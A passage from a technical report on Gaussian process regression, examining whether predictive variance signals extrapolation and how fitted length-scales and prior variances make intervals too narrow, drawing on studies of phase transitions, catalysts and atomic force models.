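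D'Angelo and Henning compared several kernels on two clusters of points in the plane, and all of them fitted the task well. The variance was low on the clusters and high elsewhere with the squared exponential kernel, but the variance with the ReLU kernel didn't follow the data. They also fitted ordinary networks of limited width, using a slow but accurate sampling method, and these behaved like their infinitely wide counterparts. On data arranged in two concentric rings, ReLU networks didn't give high uncertainty in the centre or between the rings. Networks with a cosine activation, whose kernel is close to the squared exponential, recovered its behaviour on the two clusters. So the problem is the prior implied by the architecture, and better computation wouldn't fix it.

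Their experiment with a periodic function raises a harder question because the prior is good in this case. They fitted the same data twice, once with a squared exponential kernel and once with a periodic kernel.

| | Squared exponential | Periodic |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared test error | 0.029 ± 0.016 | 0.014 ± 0.008 |
| Log marginal likelihood | −27.6 | −23.5 |
| Variance rises away from the data | yes | no |

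The periodic kernel halved the average test error, although the two kernels' error ranges overlap. It also had the higher marginal likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the training data, so a user choosing between the kernels in the standard way would pick it. But its variance was low in every cycle and no longer showed where the data were. D'Angelo and Henning argue that this conflict is general, because a model generalizes better when its prior is restricted to functions like the true one, but high uncertainty on OOD inputs requires a prior rich enough to contain functions that disagree there. Their support is a bound on generalization error that is tighter when the fitted model stays close to its prior.

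### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

For one GP with a constant prior variance, it is. The predictive mean at x∗ is itself a random quantity before the measurements arrive. Its variance, over data sets drawn from the prior, is k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k∗, which is exactly the amount that the measurements subtract from the variance at x∗. Therefore

prior variance = variance of the predictive mean + predictive variance

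At any point, a Gaussian process's prior variance equals the variance removed by conditioning on the data plus the variance that remains, so the more a distant prediction depends on the data, the narrower its interval must be. Far from the data, the squared exponential kernel leaves all of the prior variance in place, whereas with the periodic kernel, conditioning can remove nearly all of it.

A prior variance that grows with distance relaxes the constraint, because the variance the data remove and the variance that remains can then both grow. In the example with three measurements on a line, the linear kernel has a prior variance of 101 at x = 10. The data remove more than 98 percent of it, but the remaining standard deviation of 1.33 is still about fifteen times that at x = 1. Rasmussen's random walks work in the same way. They extrapolate the trend, and their uncertainty still increases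 with distance, so it can serve as a warning.

Adding kernels together helps a model extrapolate repeating patterns. Suppose a function is the sum of a periodic part with variance 1 and an irregular part with variance 0.1, and the irregular part has a squared exponential kernel. If the data cover many cycles, the model can learn the periodic part almost perfectly. Far from the data, the prediction continues the cycle, while the standard deviation rises to about 0.32, the prior standard deviation of the irregular part. This rise still warns of extrapolation, though it levels off and is smaller than the rise with a squared exponential kernel alone.

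Users who mainly want to detect unfamiliar inputs can also predict with the kernel that generalizes best and calculate a second variance with a squared exponential kernel, to use only as a measure of distance from the data. With fixed hyperparameters, calculating this second variance requires only the training inputs. In D'Angelo and Henning's example, this would flag every cycle beyond the data without changing the periodic prediction.

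The flag would then mean only that the input is far from the data. In the periodic example, the predictions at flagged inputs are good as long as the function does repeat, and a user who rejected them all would lose the benefit of the right prior. If the pattern breaks down outside the data, the periodic kernel's interval doesn't show it. But the distance measure does identify the predictions that depend on the pattern continuing, and someone who knows the subject then has to decide whether it will.

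## Does the variance match the error outside the training range?

Researchers can test the variance as a warning by fitting a GP in one region and comparing its predictions with the true values in another. The results seem to conflict, mainly because users want different things from the variance, and a GP can provide one without the others. Some users want ranking, meaning a larger variance where the errors are larger. Others want detection, meaning a threshold on the variance that separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Engineers and statisticians often want the variance to be the right size, so that intervals contain the true value as often as they should.

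### Ranking, detection and size

The usual measure of ranking is Spearman's rank correlation between the standard deviations and the absolute errors. It is 1 if the inputs have the same order by both, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For detection, the usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher variance than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Coverage measures whether the variances are the right size, as does the average ratio of squared error to variance, which should be 1.

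Here is an invented example with six predictions.

| Inside the training range? | Standard deviation | Absolute error | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| yes | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| yes | 0.15 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| no | 0.30 | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| no | 0.40 | 1.60 | 4.0 |
| no | 0.50 | 2.50 | 5.0 |

The rank correlation is 1. Any threshold between 0.15 and 0.30 separates the two groups, so the AUROC is also 1. But the 95 percent intervals contain the true value at every input inside the range and at none outside it. Multiplying all the standard deviations by five would fix the coverage without changing the rank correlation or the AUROC, but the standard deviation at the first input would then be ten times the error.

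In the straight-line example from earlier, the variance succeeds at detection but fails at both ranking and size.

Even a correct model cannot rank its errors perfectly by standard deviation, because each error is partly due to chance. If the errors are independent and Gaussian with exactly the stated standard deviations, an input whose standard deviation is twice that of another has the larger error only 70 percent of the time. With ten times the standard deviation, it has the larger error 94 percent of the time. Researchers therefore often group predictions with similar standard deviations and compare each group's typical error with the stated standard deviations.

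### From one phase of matter to another

In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) tested a hard case of extrapolation. They trained several kinds of model on one side of a phase transition and predicted the other side, for five physical systems. A phase transition is a change in a material's behaviour at a critical point, such as the temperature at which a heated magnet loses its magnetism. For each fit, they started with 2,000 points, held out a fifth, and chose every hyperparameter from the training side alone. For the GP, a search program combined simple kernels and selected the combination that best explained the training data, with a penalty for complexity.

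They compared the GP's variance with its squared error on two of the systems. The first is the Heisenberg model, a standard theoretical model of a magnet, for which they predicted the free energy at each temperature and magnetization. The second is a set of measurements on a superconductor, made with angle-resolved photoemission spectroscopy (ARPES). For the superconductor, they trained on temperatures from 95 to 150 kelvin and predicted from 65 to 95 kelvin, a range that includes the change of behaviour at about 90 kelvin.

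Beyond the training range, the GP's average absolute error was 5.5 percent of the standard deviation of the true values for the magnet and 5.4 percent for the superconductor, compared with 28.8 and 23.1 percent for a neural network.

Inside the training region, the variance accurately estimated the squared error, and almost every point lay within two standard deviations of the prediction. Below the transition, the variance was too small by a factor of about ten for the magnet and five for the superconductor, so the standard deviation was too small by factors of about 3.2 and 2.2. If the errors there were Gaussian, centred on zero and underestimated by the same factor at every point, a 95 percent interval would contain the true value about 46 percent of the time for the magnet and 62 percent for the superconductor. Wei and colleagues don't report the actual coverage, which may be higher if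 a few large errors account for most of the underestimate.

The variance did rise where the error rose, and they conclude that it shows where the predictions fail but not by how much. The evidence that it can rank predictions by error is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because their comparison averages over the second input and five repetitions. The comparison shows that the average variance tracked the average error as temperature changed, which is easier than ranking individual predictions. They also found that the variance underestimated the error more severely the further they extrapolated, so no single correction factor would have been right at every temperature.

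### Why a change of regime makes the variance too small

The formula for the magnet shows how this can happen. Apart from a constant, the free energy at temperature T and magnetization m is

(1 − T_c/T) m²/2 + (T_c/T)³ m⁴/12

where the critical temperature T_c is 1.5. The training temperatures ran from 3 down to 2, and the test temperatures from 2 down to 1.

| Temperature | Coefficient of m² | Coefficient of m⁴ |
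|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.035 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 1 | −0.250 | 0.281 |

This formula has no jump at the critical temperature. The coefficient of m² passes smoothly through zero, and below that temperature the free energy has two minima instead of one. But the coefficients change much faster in the test region. The coefficient of m⁴ rises about ten times as much over the test temperatures (0.246) as over the training temperatures (0.025).

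The GP's hyperparameters reflect how the function varies between temperatures 2 and 3, and the variance formula assumes that it varies in the same way below 2. If the function's typical departures from the fitted trend are 3.2 times larger below 2 than the hyperparameters imply, the variance there is too small by a factor of about ten. A perfect fit to the training data would not prevent this. More measurements between 2 and 3 would prevent it only if they led the user to a different kernel or hyperparameters.

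The error and the variance are both small at the edge of the data, where the last measurements still constrain the function, and both grow farther out as that constraint weakens. This common cause gives the two curves a similar shape, but they can grow at different rates because the variance's rate depends on the hyperparameters and the error's depends on the function.

The variance's ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because the variance was too small for both the magnet and the superconductor, and only the superconductor's kernel has a constant prior variance to level off at. That kernel is the sum of a Matérn 5/2 and a squared exponential kernel. For the magnet, the search selected a squared exponential kernel multiplied by three linear kernels.

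### Estimating the size of the error in other ways

Wei and colleagues also tried estimating the mean squared error on the far side of the transition from a few measurements there. For the magnet, an estimate from twenty random points was less than half the true value more often than not, and the bias disappeared only with several hundred points. The GP's root mean squared error for the magnet was 18 percent of the standard deviation of the true values, more than three times its average absolute error, so a small share of the points probably accounts for most of the squared error. A small sample is likely to miss those points and give too low an estimate.

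Their preferred method gives up on the GP's variance and bounds the ratio between the two regions' errors. Suppose the error of the fitted curve is a weighted sum of known functions φ₁, …, φ_N. Let B be the matrix of the average products φᵢφⱼ over the training region, and A the same matrix for the test region. Then

mean squared error in the test region ≤ λ × mean squared error in the training region

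where λ is the largest number for which A**v** = λB**v** has a nonzero solution **v**. Computing λ requires no measurements, only the two regions and the list of functions.

If the training region runs from 0 to 1 and the error is a straight-line function of the input, the mean squared error between 1 and 2 can be up to 13.9 times that in the training region, and between 9 and 10 up to 974 times. This upper bound keeps growing with distance, unlike a variance that levels off. In experiments with polynomials and with random Fourier features (a finite set of random cosine waves that approximates a kernel), the bound was always higher than the actual ratio.

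The method has a problem similar to the one with B in the norm bounds, because it assumes that the error has a particular form outside the data. Of the five systems, only the magnet satisfies this assumption exactly. The bound also doesn't apply to the GP, because the GP's function space contains functions that are tiny in the training region and large elsewhere, so the ratio has no upper limit. Wei and colleagues use random Fourier features as a stand-in for the GP and find similar error ratios for the two models, but they have no proof that the bound carries over.

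### Catalysts with more cobalt

With data from materials laboratories, it can also be hard to decide whether the uncertainty has risen at all. Feng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested extrapolation in *SPARC*, a system for choosing materials experiments, on 462 measurements of catalysts that release oxygen from water. They trained on the 406 with low cobalt levels and predicted the 56 with higher levels. In a second test, on catalysts that oxidize formate, they trained on 214 records and predicted 92 from the far end of the main direction in which the inputs vary.

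Their predictor averages three GPs with different kernels, giving more weight to those that predict held-out data better. If the weights are π_m, the individual predictions μ_m, the individual variances v_m and the combined prediction μ, the combined variance is

Σ π_m [v_m + (μ_m − μ)²]

so it includes both the GPs' own variances and their disagreement. They summarized the warning as the average standard deviation outside the training range divided by the average inside it.

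The result depends on how one calculates the average inside the training range. At a training input, a GP's standard deviation is low partly because the model has used the measurement there. In the one-observation example, it is 0.10 at the measured input but would be 1.00 without that measurement. The model has no measurement at a new input, so the fair comparison is with held-out records, whose measurements were also left out when the model was fitted.

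| Test | Ratio, in-sample | Ratio, held-out | Ratio, calibrated | Coverage of 90% intervals, calibrated | R² outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen catalysts | 1.75 | 1.73 | 2.90 | 100% | −7.74 |
| Formate catalysts | 1.27 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 98% | 0.52 |

The choice of comparison hardly matters for the oxygen catalysts. For the formate catalysts, the apparent rise shrinks from 27 percent to 13 percent without the in-sample comparison, so that comparison accounts for about half of the rise. The main text of *SPARC* gives the in-sample ratios, and its supplement gives both sets.

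Even a fair ratio is only indirect evidence that the standard deviation can detect extrapolation. If standard deviations vary widely within each group, the groups may overlap almost completely despite a 13 percent difference between their averages, and no threshold would separate them.

The calibrated version applies two correction factors. The first matches the standard deviations to the errors on held-out training records. The second, between one and four, increases with the input's distance from the training data. With both, the ratio for the oxygen catalysts rises to 2.90, and the 90 percent intervals contain all 56 true values. If the intervals had exactly 90 percent coverage and the records were independent, the chance of containing all 56 would be below 0.3 percent, so the intervals are probably too wide.

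The predictions were very poor, with an R² of −7.74. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. Here the mean squared error was almost nine times what a user would get by predicting the average of the 56 records. Calibration changed only the standard deviations, so it could not improve the predictions. The intervals correctly indicated that the predictions were unreliable, but they were too wide to use instead. Feng and colleagues note that one has to read a large ratio together with the error and the coverage.

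They then left out one cobalt level at a time and predicted it from the others. The calibrated ratio was 2.19 for the lowest level and 1.41 for the highest, but 0.98 for the second lowest, which has data on both sides. The formate catalysts showed the same pattern, with ratios of 3.23 and 1.26 at the two ends and 0.78 for one of the groups in between. A useful extrapolation signal should behave this way, but the correction for distance contributes to these ratios, so we can't tell from them how well the GP variance would do alone.

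### Models of atomic forces

Chemists and materials scientists have used GP variances as warnings for more than a decade in interatomic potentials. These models predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and the forces on them, much faster than a quantum-mechanical calculation. The Gaussian approximation potential does this with a GP. It treats the total energy as a sum of contributions, one from each atom, that depend on the atom's surroundings. Distance from the training data therefore means how much one atom's surroundings differ from those in the data. *Gaussian Approximation Potential* (2010) proposes running a new quantum calculation when the variance exceeds a tolerance.

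John (2016), in *Many-Body Coarse-Grained Interactions using Gaussian Approximation Potentials*, extends the method to models that treat groups of atoms as single units, and warns users against reading too much into the variance. In practice, according to John, it measures only distance from the training points. John chose its upper limit, the prior variance, by physical reasoning because fitting it would have taken too long, and its lower limit is a small constant that the software adds for numerical reasons. Neither limit indicates how large the error is. If the user sets the noise too low, the model overfits and still gives a tiny variance near the training points. But John considers the variance very useful for discovering that a simulation has entered a region without data, which this report calls detection.

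Some later work no longer treats the variance as an estimate of the error's size. *Active learning of reactive Bayesian force fields* (2021) divides the variance of each atom's energy by the prior variance. The result, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the initial uncertainty that remains after training. It has no unit of energy, so it can't be read as an error bar on the energy.

Extrapolation is also easier to detect by looking at one atom at a time, because it can be local. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026) points out that it may be confined to a defect or a reaction while the surrounding material stays within the training distribution. Suppose a simulation has 1,000 atoms, each with an energy variance of 0.01 and independent errors, and one atom moves into unfamiliar surroundings, where its variance rises to 1.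 The standard deviation for that atom grows tenfold, but the standard deviation of the total energy grows by only 5 percent, from 3.16 to 3.32.

Holzenkamp, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of uncertainty estimations for Gaussian process regression*, measured how well the variance matches the error for five molecules, including benzene and aspirin. They trained each GP on 1,000 random arrangements of a molecule's atoms and tested it on others from the same source, so the study does not test distribution shift. The least certain predictions come closest to extrapolation because they tend to be for unusual arrangements.

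Across all predictions, the intervals had about the right coverage in nearly every case. But when Holzenkamp and colleagues grouped the predictions by standard deviation, the errors in the high-uncertainty groups often were not centred on zero. Their spread was close to the predicted standard deviation, but most were in the same direction. Such a bias can greatly reduce an interval's coverage. If the predicted standard deviation is 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 but are centred on 2, the 95 percent interval contains the true value only 48 percent of the time.

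Reversion to the prior mean could produce such a bias. If the unusual arrangements mostly have higher energies than average, a prediction that reverts towards the average will be too low for most of them. Holzenkamp and colleagues attribute the bias more generally to wrong model assumptions, and note that a model based on such assumptions can hardly be expected to measure the resulting error. In most cases the bias grew with the standard deviation. They therefore recommend using the standard deviation to find predictions with large errors, but not to state how large those errors may be.

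Fisher, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation*, likewise hold that real data generally violate a GP's assumptions and make its uncertainty estimates overconfident. They correct the size of these estimates with conformal prediction and use the GP's covariances to capture errors that cancel, as errors often do in energy differences. As described earlier, the conformal guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases.

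### Comparisons with ensembles

The most common alternative to a GP's variance is an ensemble. The user trains several models that differ in their data or starting values and uses the disagreement between their predictions to estimate the uncertainty.

An ensemble of GPs is a poor choice for detecting extrapolation, because far from the data the mean predictions of all its members return to the same prior mean. For example, two measurements at x = 0 might give 1.9 and 2.1. We can train one GP on each, with the same prior and noise variance as in the earlier examples, and compare the difference between their mean predictions with the standard deviation of a single GP trained on both.

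| Distance from the measurements | Difference between the two GPs | Standard deviation of the single GP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

The disagreement is largest at the measurements and vanishes where there are no data, just as the KRLS band did.

Holzenkamp and colleagues tested two ensembles of GPs on their molecules, and both did badly even without any shift. One consisted of two GPs, each trained on half the data. Its errors had almost the same distribution whether the two models agreed or disagreed, so disagreement didn't help rank predictions by likely error. The other used many random resamples of the data and was often no more informative. The single GP had better overall coverage in every test except benzene with one of the two ways of representing the molecule, where the pair of GPs did better.

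Ensembles of neural networks don't share a prior mean, so their members can diverge outside the training data. But they may not diverge by the right amount, and they can also be overconfident. In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), the 90 percent intervals from ensembles of five networks contained between 34 and 84 percent of the true values, depending on the data set. The intervals were too narrow, but we can't tell from this result whether a GP would do better on unfamiliar molecules. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that few earlier studies had compared uncertainty methods under distribution shift in realistic materials problems.

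The phase-transition experiments compare the GP's predictions with the network's, but not their uncertainties. The GP had the smaller average error on four of the five systems. The fifth was a layer of fluid heated from below. Its training data came from strong heating, where the fluid circulates, and its test data came mostly from weak heating, where the fluid is still. On this system, the network's average error was 9.8 percent of the standard deviation of the true values, compared with 13.5 percent for the GP. The temperature profile in still fluid is the same however weak the heating, and the network's output happened to level off outside the training data.

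## Can the prior be learned from the data at hand?

In the phase-transition experiments, the interval for the magnet was too narrow below the critical temperature because the GP had learned its hyperparameters from data above it. Most users don't know the length-scale or the prior variance in advance, so they too estimate both from measurements outside the region where they want predictions.

### What the marginal likelihood rewards

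The usual method is maximum marginal likelihood, which selects the hyperparameters under which the measurements would have been most probable. "Marginal" means that this probability averages over all the functions in the prior. With C for K + σ²I, its logarithm is

ln p(**y**) = −½ (**y** − **m**)ᵀ C⁻¹ (**y** − **m**) − ½ ln det C − (n/2) ln 2π

The first term is minus half of β, the measure of surprise from the discussion of Student-t processes, so it penalizes a prior that makes the measurements surprising. The second penalizes a prior that spreads its probability over many possible data sets, such as one with a large variance or a short length-scale. Maximum likelihood therefore favours the most restrictive prior that the measurements don't contradict. Neither term depends on inputs where no measurement was taken.

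In the one-observation example, C is the single number s² + σ². The length-scale doesn't appear in it, so every length-scale fits equally well. The best-fitting prior variance s² is y² − σ², or zero if that is negative. With σ² = 0.01, an observation of 2 gives a prior variance of 3.99. An observation of 0.1 gives zero, which leaves the model with no uncertainty about the function at any input.

More measurements make such extremes less likely, but small data sets often do not determine the length-scale. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) note in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* that both short and long length-scales can fit a small data set, and that maximum likelihood may then return one that is too long.

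### The cost of a wrong length-scale or prior variance

Suppose the true function comes from the prior of the one-observation example, with a variance and length-scale of 1, but the model uses a length-scale of 3. The prediction at x∗ is wy, where w is the model's covariance k∗ divided by s² + σ². With k₀ for the true covariance, the variance of the actual error is

s² − 2wk₀ + w²(s² + σ²)

At distance 3, w is 0.60 and k₀ is 0.01, so this variance is 1.35 and the standard deviation of the error is 1.16. The model's standard deviation is 0.80, so its 95 percent interval contains the true value about 82 percent of the time. Ignoring the measurement and predicting the prior mean would reduce the standard deviation of the error to 1.

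If instead the length-scale is right but the model's prior standard deviation is a third of the true one, the 95 percent interval far from the data extends 0.65 true standard deviations on each side and contains the true value about 49 percent of the time.

| Distance | Reported standard deviation, length-scale 3 | Actual standard deviation of the error | Coverage, length-scale 3 | Coverage, prior standard deviation ⅓ |
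|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 56% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.19 | 68% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 82% | 49% |
| 6 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 95% | 49% |

A length-scale that is too long does the most damage just beyond the data, where the model still relies on measurements that are no longer relevant. The damage disappears farther out, once the prediction has returned to the prior. A prior variance that is too small affects every distant input, no matter how far away it is.

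### How the fitted prior variance can shrink

With exact measurements and a fixed length-scale, maximum likelihood has a simple solution for the prior variance. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, build their analysis on the formula

fitted prior standard deviation = ‖prediction curve‖ / √n

where the norm is the one for a prior variance of 1. If the true function f belongs to the kernel's space, the prediction curve never has a larger norm than f does. The fitted standard deviation is therefore at most ‖f‖/√n, and it shrinks towards zero as measurements accumulate.

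The error is at most ‖f‖ times the unscaled standard deviation, by the norm bound described earlier. Karvonen and colleagues use this to prove that the ratio of the error to the reported standard deviation grows at most like √n, which they call slow overconfidence at worst. They don't prove that overconfidence occurs for every function, and for some very smooth functions the intervals are too wide.

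This proof doesn't require the measurements to fill the region, so it also covers distant inputs, where the worst case can occur. For example, suppose a user has a Matérn 3/2 kernel with a length-scale of 1, and the function near the data is a single bump of height 1 centred on zero. The user measures it exactly at n inputs between −1 and 1, including zero. The prediction curve is the bump itself, with norm 1, so the fitted prior standard deviation is 1/√n. At x = 10, the 95 percent interval is ±0.98 with 4 measurements, ±0.39 with 25 and ±0.20 with 100. The function could rise to 1 at x = 10 without changing any of the measurements, so the interval narrows even though the user has learned nothing about the function there.

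The narrowing makes sense among the data. A function in the kernel's space is smoother than a typical draw from the prior, so interpolation errors are smaller than the model predicts. Karvonen and colleagues also show that the fitted variance grows when the function is rougher than such draws. That part of their theory assumes that the measurements cover the region evenly and ever more densely, so it bears only indirectly on extrapolation.

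Cross-validation is the main alternative to maximum likelihood. In the leave-one-out version, the user predicts each measurement from all the others. If the length-scale and the ratio of noise to prior variance are held fixed, the best factor for rescaling the variance is the average of (error / standard deviation)².

*Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* (Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2023) compares maximum likelihood with leave-one-out cross-validation for the Brownian motion kernel, which produces continuous but very jagged functions. The paper proves that cross-validation can give intervals of the right size for functions with a wider range of smoothness than maximum likelihood can. In one example, the true function was much smoother than the functions this kernel produces. The fitted variance was 0.067 with maximum likelihood, which made the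 intervals unnecessarily wide, and 0.019 with cross-validation, which gave intervals that looked about right.

These results also concern exact measurements that become ever denser within a fixed interval. Beyond the last measurement, cross-validation gives a standard deviation about 1.9 times smaller than maximum likelihood does. This may be a disadvantage there, as neither method was fitted to prediction errors outside the data.

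The straight-line example shows the same effect. With the length-scale kept at 1 and the ratio of noise to prior variance fixed, fitting the three measurements at 0, 0.5 and 1 lowers the prior standard deviation from 1 to 0.73 by maximum likelihood and to 0.45 by cross-validation. At x = 10, where the true value is 10, the interval of two standard deviations shrinks from ±2 to ±1.5 with maximum likelihood and ±0.9 with cross-validation. Cross-validation does worse here because it mostly tests easy predictions between or just beside the measurements.

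### How the fitted length-scale can be too long

For the squared exponential kernel, Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*, prove that maximum likelihood tends to oversmooth. Their theorem concerns self-similar functions, in which the strength of the detail at each frequency stays between two fixed multiples of the same power law. For these functions, the probability that the 95 percent credible region contains the true function tends to zero as the number of observations, n, grows. Widening the region doesn't help if the factor grows more slowly than √(ln n). For much smoother functions, whose fine detail decays exponentially, the region is reliable after it is widened by a constant factor.

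The proof uses a slightly simplified kernel and an idealized model in which the user observes the whole curve with noise. Hadji and Szábo also simulated ordinary regression with the standard kernel. They compared the usual 95 percent interval with two corrections, using 1,000 noisy measurements spread randomly between 0 and 1, and 100 repetitions.

| Interval | Coverage at x = 0.25 | Coverage at the function's peak | Average width |
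|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 57% | 0% | 0.18 |
| Widened by a factor of ln n | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Shorter length-scale | 97% | 50% | 0.43 |

At a third input, x = 0.75, the uncorrected interval had 97 percent coverage. So the same fit can be reliable at one input and fail completely at another, even where data are plentiful. Hadji and Szábo prefer the shorter length-scale because its intervals are much narrower than the widened ones, though they still missed the peak half the time.

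Shortening the length-scale makes the interval widen sooner away from the data, but the interval still levels off at the same prior standard deviation. The other correction, multiplying by ln n, raises that level by a factor of 6.9 for 1,000 measurements. This factor depends only on the number of measurements, so it is the same whether the function stays flat outside the data or keeps rising.

*Adaptive Bayesian credible sets in regression with a Gaussian process prior* (Sniekers and van der Vaart, 2015) proves a positive result. After the prior variance is estimated and the intervals are widened by a constant, they cover the true function at most of the measured inputs, provided the function satisfies an "extrapolation condition". This condition, which is unrelated to new inputs despite its name, requires that the function's coarser detail indicate how much finer detail the noise may be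 hiding.

The most extreme failure can occur with only two measurements. Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, consider exact measurements that all differ from the prior mean by the same amount. They prove that, for Matérn and similar kernels, the most likely length-scale is then infinite and the predictive variance is zero everywhere. If both measurements are exactly 2, the model predicts 2 at every input with complete certainty. This can happen in practice, for example when a user models the difference between two computer simulations and one is always higher by a constant.

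Small changes in the data can therefore change the predictions drastically, which is what "ill-posed" means. Leave-one-out cross-validation has the same problem, and neither estimating the prior mean nor fitting the prior variance together with the length-scale solves it. Adding a noise term prevents a variance of exactly zero, but the interval may still be far too narrow. For example, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the most likely length-scale for three measurements of exactly 2 is still infinite, and the predictive standard deviation is 0.06 at every distance from the data.

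With several inputs, the length-scale of just one can also become infinite. Karvonen and Oates show that this happens when the measurements form a grid and the output doesn't change along that input. The model then ignores the input, which is often convenient. But if pressure made no difference between 1 and 2 atmospheres, the variance would not rise at 100 atmospheres, and the user would get no warning.

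### Averaging over hyperparameters

A Bayesian can treat the hyperparameters as unknown too, giving them a prior of their own, called a hyperprior. The model then averages over all their values in proportion to the hyperprior times the marginal likelihood. Its variance has two parts:

average of the predictive variances + variance of the predictive means

According to *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (Lalchand, Burt and colleagues, 2022), it is well known that maximum likelihood can underestimate predictive uncertainty because it ignores uncertainty about the hyperparameters. Averaging predictions over the hyperparameters accounts for that uncertainty, but it usually requires sampling many values, which takes more computation. *Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) notes that the likelihood often has flat ridges, along which different combinations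 of hyperparameters fit almost equally well, so a single best value leaves out others that remain plausible.

Suppose the data leave two prior standard deviations, 1 and ⅓, equally probable. Far from the data, averaging over them gives a 95 percent interval of ±1.64. If the true standard deviation is 1, this interval has 90 percent coverage, compared with 49 percent for a user who had chosen ⅓. But if the true standard deviation is 10 and the hyperprior rules it out, coverage is only 13 percent. Where the likelihood is flat, the hyperprior largely determines the answer, so the user is still making an assumption, now about the distribution of the standard deviation rather than its value.

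### Bounds for unknown hyperparameters

Capone and colleagues turn the same idea into an error bound. They assume that nature draws the hyperparameters from a known hyperprior and then draws the function from the corresponding GP. From the data, they compute a range of length-scales, from ℓ′ to ℓ″, that contains the true one with probability 1 − δ. They then use the standard deviation for the shortest length-scale in the range, which rises fastest away from the data, and multiply it by a factor. With one input, the factor is

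√(ℓ″/ℓ′) × (√β₀ + 2|**y**|/σ)

where √β₀ is the largest factor that would be needed if the length-scale were known. If that factor holds with probability 1 − ρ, the new bound holds at all inputs at once with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ). The term 2|**y**|/σ allows for the difference between the predictions that two length-scales in the range would give.

This factor can be large. In the one-observation example, with y = 2 and length-scales from 1 to 3, it is more than 69, so the bound allows errors of more than 69 prior standard deviations far from the data. Capone and colleagues consider the proven factor impractical and set its square to 2 in their experiments, which gives a band of about 1.4 standard deviations on each side. This band still uses the cautious choice of length-scale, but the guarantee no longer applies to it.

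The next table shows how often test points fell outside this band. If the GP had the right hyperparameters, the true function would fall outside a band of this width 16 percent of the time.

| Data set and number of measurements | Cautious length-scale | Maximum likelihood | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 35% | 48% | 44% |
| Mauna Loa carbon dioxide, 50 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
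| Robot arm, 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |
| Robot arm, 10,000 | 1% | 97% | not run |

The cautious choice did best or tied for best in every test. But its violations on the house prices rose from 19 to 35 percent with nine times as much data, perhaps because the range of plausible length-scales narrowed faster than the errors shrank. Capone and colleagues chose the test points at random from the same data as the training points, so these figures don't measure extrapolation. In a control experiment that comes closer to measuring it, they trained GPs on ten measurements of a simulated robot arm and used the variances to set the strength of the controller. Of the three versions, only the cautious one kept the tracking error within the desired limit over 100 simulations. Capone and colleagues attribute this to its variance rising more quickly away from the data.

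A shorter length-scale doesn't change the width at which the interval levels off. For distant inputs, the cautious choice also has to include the prior variance, which their method allows. The result then depends on how large a variance the hyperprior permits.

Later work has not removed the need for such an assumption. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) points out that the guarantee requires known hyperpriors. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2019) describes an earlier alternative, which gradually shortens the length-scales and raises the norm bound until the model's function space contains the true function. This helps a user who is searching for a maximum and can tolerate early mistakes, but the intervals may be wrong until the space is large enough, and the user cannot tell from the data when that happens. Control engineers typically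 still fit the hyperparameters by maximum likelihood and then hold them fixed when they compute safety bounds, according to *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026).

### Learning the width from errors

Other recent methods correct the interval directly. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (2023) discards the usual variance and trains a second GP only for the width of the interval. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) keeps the GP's prediction and fits a new error distribution to its standardized errors. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) changes the Bayesian update to favor good predictive distributions, and reports better calibration than standard GPs when the model is wrong.

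All of these learn from errors at observed inputs. *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026), for example, compares errors with variances at those inputs and smooths the resulting corrections to extend them to new inputs. If the assumed smoothness is badly wrong, the correction is too small, because the mismatch between errors and variances is smaller at the observed inputs than at the new ones.

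### More data in the same region

One might hope that a large enough data set would at least determine the length-scale and the prior variance. In 2004 Zhang proved that for Matérn kernels with up to three inputs, it does not. As Kaufman and Shaby (2011) explain in *The Role of the Range Parameter for Estimation and Prediction in Geostatistics*, ever denser measurements in a bounded region determine only the ratio

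s² / ℓ^(2ν)

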